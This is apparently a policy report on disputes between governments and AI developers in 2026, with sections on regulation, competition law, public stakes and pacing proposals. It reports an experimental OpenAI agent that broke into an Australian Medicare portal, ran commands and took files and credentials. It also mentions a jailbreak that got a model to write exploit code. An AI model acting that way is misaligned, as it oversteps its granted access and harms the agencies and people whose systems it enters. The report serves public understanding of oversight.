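A case report can prove that something is possible. The Horizon case shows that courts can fail to notice when a computer records a debt that doesn't exist, and the 12 November case shows that moving traffic to healthy servers can be unsafe. We can't estimate from either case how likely another system is to fail in the same way, because people investigate failures and seldom write reports about software that worked.

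The FAA's equipment is a rare case in which someone had counted the successful installations. L3Harris or its partners had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Even if each installation had a 4 per cent chance of failing, a run of 68 successes would happen about one time in 16. The 68 successes were therefore too few to rule out a 4 per cent failure rate, which is far too high for a network that can ground a country's flights.

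With Horizon, even the number of cases was in dispute. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters who reported a shortfall that nobody else had the problem, so each case seemed isolated and unexplained. The pattern became clear only when Bates and the others compared their stories. Banks and hospitals that use AI from the same supplier could also miss a shared fault if only the supplier sees all their complaints.

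## Disputes between governments and AI companies over access, use and disclosure

A supplier that sees all the complaints about a system can often decide how much to tell a government about them. In 2026, governments and AI companies clashed over what companies must disclose, what a state may do with a company's model, and when it may have the model switched off. Each government wanted more control over a company, but getting it would not necessarily have given citizens more control over their government.

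### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic and the US defence department (the Pentagon) had a dispute early in the year over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, a briefing for government contractors, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose.

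Defence secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Under the designation, military contractors were to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic warned it could lose billions of dollars.

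Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had raised Anthropic's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin also found that Anthropic had no back door into models already installed in national security systems.

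Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that a government can reject a supplier's terms as a customer, but can't use its other powers to punish the supplier for them.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the second law. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

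The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions. The two findings about the technology are compatible, because a company that can't access a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could be used against them in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

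### Who should decide how a state uses a private model

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier that can rule out a lawful military operation is making defence policy without being accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general or cut his budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers and voters can't remove them.

Someone also has to interpret the restrictions. Suppose a system picks targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one. People could reasonably disagree about whether that weapon is "fully autonomous". If Anthropic decides, it needs to know about secret operations, and a commander can't wait for its lawyers during a battle.

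Anthropic's best argument is that a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects people only as well as the law does. Many limits on surveillance have been practical. If an official can read 200 messages a day, reading 20 million a day takes 100,000 officials, and few governments would pay for that. A model could read them all for the price of the compute, without any change in the law. It would also replace officials who might have refused or told a journalist, which is one reason writers on AI-enabled coups want models to refuse some orders. Anthropic adds that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and a developer is well placed to know how its model fails.

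But a contract is a poor substitute for a law, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic can abandon its restrictions, as it abandoned its promise to pause training that same February. The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make the final decision, and Anthropic has the stronger one about whether existing law is adequate. Congress could address both questions by deciding which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow, whoever supplies the model.

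Anthropic could contest the government's decision in court, and it won an initial order within four weeks. Citizens learned from the dispute what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, but they had no comparable way to challenge those uses or to find out how the military was already using Claude.

The Pentagon was also less able to stop using Claude than it appeared. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. Lin thought the government's continued interest in working with Anthropic was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. But the Pentagon may have distrusted Anthropic and kept using Claude because it could not replace it quickly.

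By late September, the state held the stronger position over defence work and could exclude Anthropic from it. But the state had originally wanted Claude without the restrictions, and neither ruling gave it that.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department had more immediate power over Anthropic than the Pentagon did. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access to both. The order required an export licence for any foreign person to use either model, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign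 employees. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, from a Russian technology site, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

John (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*, explains that Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer in the world. This included Americans, even though the order did not forbid them to use the models.

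Those customers had relied on Fable 5 for only three days. The order named no other models, so most customers could presumably return to an older version of Claude. The same order would do much more damage to customers who had used a model for years. An insurer that had used one to handle claims since 2023 might have nobody left who could take over the next morning.

The government cited national security. The dispute apparently began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that similar requests worked on less powerful models, including its competitors'.

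Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped bring the problem to the government's attention (Financial Express, *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*). Amazon owns part of Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension, which makes its warning more credible. But it also has a stake in OpenAI, which stood to gain. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government still had not told Anthropic the reason for the restrictions.

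Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had first agreed to do more to identify risks, to cooperate with the government on new releases and to report malicious activity. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, but only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The department had thus used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, as something close to a licensing system for new models. The dispute ended through negotiation, apparently before any court had considered whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

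There is a good case for letting a government act this quickly. If a jailbreak helped amateurs attack power stations, it would be reckless to leave the model running until a judge could hear both sides. The race models also suggest that a developer will seldom stop voluntarily while its rivals continue, and in this case a government stopped one in an evening.

But officials were the only people outside Anthropic who used any of the four abilities effectively, and the one they used was stopping the system. Customers received no detailed reasons and had no hearing. An American customer could at least complain to a member of Congress, while a customer in Lyon had no vote in the country that made the decision. Switching to another American developer would not have protected the French customer from a similar order, so for this risk, the concentration of AI development by country matters more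 than its concentration by firm. The US government would have found it much harder to switch off an open-weight model already running on the customer's own computers.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

The Australian government had no such power over OpenAI in June, because it did not know anything had happened. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

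The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read any patient's records.

The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that parliament later published. The last date is calculated from the article's report that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

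| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

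OpenAI sent its email to the agency's address for security tips from the public. It wrote that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. IT-Online reports that OpenAI said in its apology on 28 September that the model had retrieved some. A deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team knew of the breach by then, but the meeting does not show that Altman did.

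On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to come. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but accepted that it should have told the people affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

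OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring AI companies to report breaches. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says they acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them. The companies' view does not settle what the law requires, but the government's plan for a new duty suggests that it also saw a gap in the law.

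Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. It also reported that the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe.

A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But 54 of the 83 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that period. To shorten it, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. OpenAI has promised more monitoring during training.

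Services Australia could not have protected itself by changing supplier, because it wasn't using the agent. It could repair its portal only once it knew about the vulnerability. OpenAI held the stronger position until September because it alone had the evidence, just as Fujitsu alone had Horizon's error logs. A regulator might struggle to check such evidence even with full access. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search its records for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

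The state had more power once the breach was public. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced mandatory reporting and a new AI safety regulator. His announcement went further than the review's recommendation on reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes as being that the government should "consider" such a duty. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027.

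The government did not publish the review's findings, however. Much of what Australians know about the delays comes from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The messages were awkward for the government as well as for OpenAI, because they showed how long the warning took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Ministers were demanding openness from the company, but they had much less reason to volunteer information about the government's own delay.

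Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the parliamentary committee's final report, which recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to laboratories. The report also recommends stopping regulators from using some compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. A company is more likely to report a breach promptly if its report can't be used to fine it. But if the reports also stay confidential, the public may not learn about incidents that officials know about. The committee also wants a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could help inform the public if the law let it read the reports and publish their contents.

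## Evidence on competition law, regulation and public ownership as means of control

Australia has chosen to create a regulator. A government can also use competition law against powerful suppliers, take a share of their profits or voting rights, or pay for a public alternative. Governments have tried all of these in other industries, though researchers know more about the effects on prices and innovation than about whether citizens gained any say.

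### Competition law

Competition authorities can block a merger, ban conduct that shuts out rivals, break up a company, or make it share something that rivals need. The best evidence on sharing comes from the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. The government sued in 1949 and settled through a consent decree in January 1956. Bell kept its telephone monopoly and its equipment maker, but it had to stay out of most other businesses and license about 7,800 existing patents for free, including those on the transistor.

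Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared this with citations of similar patents that the decree didn't cover. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by about 17 per cent over five years. Most of the increase came from small and young companies.

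In telecommunications equipment, however, they found no increase. Bell still bought from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with free patents had few customers. In a later study, Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting in telecommunications did grow after the government broke up Bell in 1984.

If a court made a dominant AI developer license its models, companies in other industries would therefore probably gain more than direct competitors, unless those competitors could also get compute and reach users. The comparison with Bell is loose because a patent publicly describes an invention, while developers keep most of the methods behind frontier models secret.

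The most important recent test of competition law is the American case against Google's search monopoly. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Google may still pay Apple and others to feature its products. The department had also asked for Google to sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

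Nearly five years passed between the lawsuit and the remedy, and both sides appealed in early 2026. Most of the AI models in the OECD's count of market leaders kept their place for only a few months. Competition law is therefore better suited to parts of the industry that change more slowly, such as cloud services and distribution, than to the models. Authorities can act faster with temporary orders. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

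Competition law can also hinder safety. If two laboratories agree to delay their next models by three months, customers get fewer new products, much as they would under a cartel. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies would need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI had asked legislators whether a joint pause would be illegal, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that laboratories could start making development safer without an exemption. Altman is right about precautions that each company takes by itself, but Amodei's worry applies to an agreement on speed. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because no company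 would need to make a deal with its rivals.

### Regulation and capture

Governments have often let natural monopolies keep their markets but regulated their prices. In the earlier example, the surviving AI developer charged $3 for a service that cost $2 on average to provide. A commission could hold the price close to $2, but only if it knew the developer's costs, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

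George Stigler and Claire Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) compared electricity rates in American states with and without regulatory commissions between 1912 and 1937, allowing for differences in fuel costs, hydroelectric power, income and city size. It found no significant effect of regulation on average rates. In 1971 Stigler suggested that this was because industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He argued that a few firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not.

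Later research complicates both findings. George Priest pointed out in 1993 that many cities had already controlled electricity prices through their franchises, so the states without commissions were not really unregulated. In 1978, Gregg Jarrell found that prices and profits rose in the states that adopted commissions early, which supports Stigler. But capture does not explain why Congress deregulated airlines the same year over the objections of most of the industry.

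More recent evidence suggests that a regulator's design affects how strict it is. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how each treats the same bank under the same rules. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors may have been more lenient because they depended more on fees from local banks or worried about the local economy. An AI regulator that relied on two or three developers for its budget, or for its staff's next jobs, might have similar reasons to be lenient.

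### European powers over models and suppliers

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the power to stop a model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the calculations that chips perform.

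Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter 2026 level of $17 billion for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, equal to about ten days of the payments it owes under its infrastructure contracts in the coming year.

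Withdrawing a model would hurt its developer much more than a fine would, but it would also hurt users. If hospitals across Europe had come to depend on the model, the Commission might not dare to order its withdrawal. A rule that lets officials stop a system therefore works best alongside a rule that requires users to prepare for losing it.

The EU has such a rule for finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan how to leave any technology supplier that supports an important function. Regulators also supervise the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no independent AI laboratory.

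The regulators can inspect these suppliers and penalise those that withhold information. The penalty is up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months, so a supplier with $365 billion in annual sales would pay up to $10 million a day. Suppliers do not have to follow the regulators' recommendations, but as a last resort national authorities can make a bank stop using a supplier. Nobody yet knows whether the exit plans would work, because moving a bank's records in an emergency is much harder than writing a plan.

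### The White House accord and draft American laws

In the United States, six companies have instead made promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

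The reliability of an audit depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI risks are harder to measure than factory emissions, so an auditor who wanted to please an AI company would probably find it even easier to misreport them.

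*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a stronger law, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, prefers product liability to official approval, as *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Product liability lets people who have been harmed sue a company without going through a ministry. But it deters much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it.

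The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects them to try to regulate AI and expects the administration to veto their legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a federal law would probably need considerable Republican support.

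### Public shares in AI companies

A company can separate the right to profits from the right to vote, as Anthropic's share classes show. A public stake might therefore make citizens richer without giving them any control.

American officials discussed government stakes in AI companies throughout 2026. In June, President Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies so that Americans would become partners (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could distribute its returns to households. Altman suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 per cent.

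The table compares these ideas with two existing arrangements. For the two proposals, it assumes ordinary shares with one vote each.

| Arrangement | Public's income | Public's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's reported proposal | 5% of profits paid out | 5%, too few to decide most questions |
| Sanders's proposal | 50% of profits paid out | 50%, enough to block but not to win alone |
| US stake in Intel (2025) | About 10% of profits paid out | Must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
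| Alaska Permanent Fund | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the fund | None in the oil companies |

The US government paid $8.9 billion for its shares in Intel, a struggling chipmaker, mostly with grants it had already promised the company, and took no seat on the board. Controlling a company through its shares would be even harder at Anthropic. All Class A shares together have at most 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, so half of them would carry only about 25 per cent.

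The income would also be modest. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, puts the company's value at its share sale at roughly $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was seeking money at $1.25 trillion. Suppose that both gave 5 per cent to a fund for 340 million Americans:

- The stake would be worth 5% × $2.75 trillion = $137.5 billion, or about $404 per person.
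- If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each person would receive about $16.
- A 50 per cent stake in both companies would pay each person about $162 a year.

If more companies joined and their combined value reached $15 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would pay each American about $88. Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. For the fund to pay every American that much, the companies would need to be worth $170 trillion, more than twice the value of the whole American stock market. Payments could become large if AI companies came to earn much of the national income. Until then, neither company would have to pay dividends, and without dividends the fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

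Alaska's experience shows that even a popular dividend depends on politicians. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but Alaskans have no individual right to a particular sum.

A public stake may also weaken regulation. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by $100 billion, a public fund that owned 5 per cent of them would lose $5 billion, and one that owned 50 per cent would lose $50 billion. Officials who had promised households a dividend from the fund would have a new reason to oppose the rule.

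Nationalisation would give the state both the income and the votes, but would not remove this conflict. America's Atomic Energy Commission, created by Congress in 1946, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. A government that took over an AI laboratory would need a similar separation, and courts and legislators would need to be able to inspect both the laboratory and its state owner. The Post Office's treatment of its subpostmasters shows that public ownership does not automatically bring these safeguards.

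### Public models and computers

A government can also build a public alternative without intervening in private companies. The most complete example is Switzerland's Apertus, a language model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers published its parameters, training code, and the means to reconstruct its training data. Researchers can therefore study how it was made, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without fearing that a supplier or a foreign government will switch it off.

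Apertus is much smaller than a frontier model. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and each token of text. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Training Apertus took just less computation than the European threshold for systemic risk. Sacks says that current frontier models need about 100 times the threshold, or 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is about 160 times as much as Apertus. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, training Apertus would cost about $11 million and a frontier model about $1.7 billion. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the work of turning a model into a product.

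The lower cost also means lower capability. On its release, Apertus did about as well as other open models of its size on tests in many languages, but the best commercial models were well ahead in mathematics and programming. It could translate a notice or sort letters, but it cannot replace an agent that finds software vulnerabilities. It affects control mainly by giving some users an alternative to commercial models.

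Public research compute could help universities check what companies say about their models. In 2023 an American government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. The four largest technology companies planned to spend more than that total every 30 hours in 2026. The pilot programme began in 2024 and relied partly on donations from companies that researchers might want to investigate, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips. In December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 320 times that number.

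Testing a model takes much less computing power than training it, so researchers do not always need many chips. A university with modest equipment and a legal right of access might hold a company to account better than one with more chips and no access.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In late 2026 the leaders of several laboratories proposed limits on their own industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued on 30 November that a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable but that companies needed to slow down. He named five elements for a law:

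- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside laboratories with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
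- Developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing certain levels of capability.

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that Amodei took bank supervision as a possible model for the embedded evaluators. Under his speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop others. Suppose a laboratory needs 60 days to turn its newest model into a better one. It could produce about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce this to between two and three. If AI then shortened the work to five days, the laboratory could produce 73 generations a year without the wait but fewer than four with it. The limit therefore has the greatest effect when AI is improving fastest. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

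Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said it would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay goes a little further than the summer's pauses, since Amodei says no incident prompted it.

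On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that companies should keep competing, because competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they want shared safety standards, because otherwise the most careful company loses customers to the others. They also want adjustable limits on how far AI surpasses people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability.

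Such limits could keep competition close, because laboratories that were behind could catch up with the leader if all had to stop at the same level for a year. An enforced limit would also make a close race less dangerous by removing most of the reward for cutting corners. The statement does not specify who would enforce the limits. C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier asked the United States to lead work on global standards that would let new companies and makers of open models compete. OpenAI had been more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an international authority with the power to inspect and restrict the most advanced projects.

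A shared limit also requires a common way to measure models. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gave the next two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. But the score also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, and it does not measure how dangerous the model is. According to Portfolio, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that perplexity alone was not enough.

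A government could instead limit risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of allowing companies less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month, though it acknowledges that such estimates are subjective. A constant risk of 1 per cent a month would still add up to about 11 per cent over a year, or about 45 per cent if five companies each ran that risk independently.

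Critics who fear a catastrophe think these plans are too weak. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's five elements but doubts that audits and risk reports would constrain companies, since a company could write one report for the law and follow another. He also says laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can report a danger only if the company lets them see it, which is a reason to require access by law.

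### Whether strict rules favour incumbents or the state

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He says its draft bill would apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same threshold as in Europe. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allows that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His main objection is to fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $68 billion in revenue would pay 0.03 per cent of it, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to pay twice that revenue. He also fears that a start-up adapting a large open-weight model would have to count the compute its original developer used to train it.

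Europe's privacy law shows that regulation can increase market concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside suppliers of tools such as advertising and analytics on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

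This is a strong argument against a low fixed threshold but a weaker one against rules for the largest developers. Amodei says his rules would fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies. Lawmakers could ensure this by, for example, setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute in the largest known training run and updating it every year. They could also exempt companies that add little training to someone else's model. Rules would then cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than their smaller competitors.

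A government could also use the power to block a model to punish a company for criticism. A judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for this reason. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", according to Stanton. Such a process might let officials stop a model immediately but require them to publish reasons within days and justify the order to a court within weeks, though secret evidence would still be hard to challenge.

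Infobae reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported a slower pace of AI development on condition that no handful of entities controlled the pace and that many countries and fields had a say. Broad representation would make it harder for one president or company to abuse that control, but it could also make the body setting the pace too slow to stop a dangerous model.

### Whom the public trusts with AI

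Polls show broad support for AI rules but little confidence in those who would make them. In a Gallup survey of American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 per cent chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies developing AI.

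The Pew Research Center found similar distrust in an August 2024 survey. About 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These answers are compatible with Gallup's, because people can want the government to make rules while doubting its competence to do so.

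In 2025, Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Many people who depend on American models therefore do not trust the US government to regulate AI, though it has the most power over those models.

These surveys predate the agent attacks, the Fable 5 suspension and the accord of 2026, so opinion may have changed. Their questions are also about control in general terms, and someone who favours slower development might answer differently if asked whether her own hospital should give up a model it uses, or whether she would accept a dividend in place of a vote.
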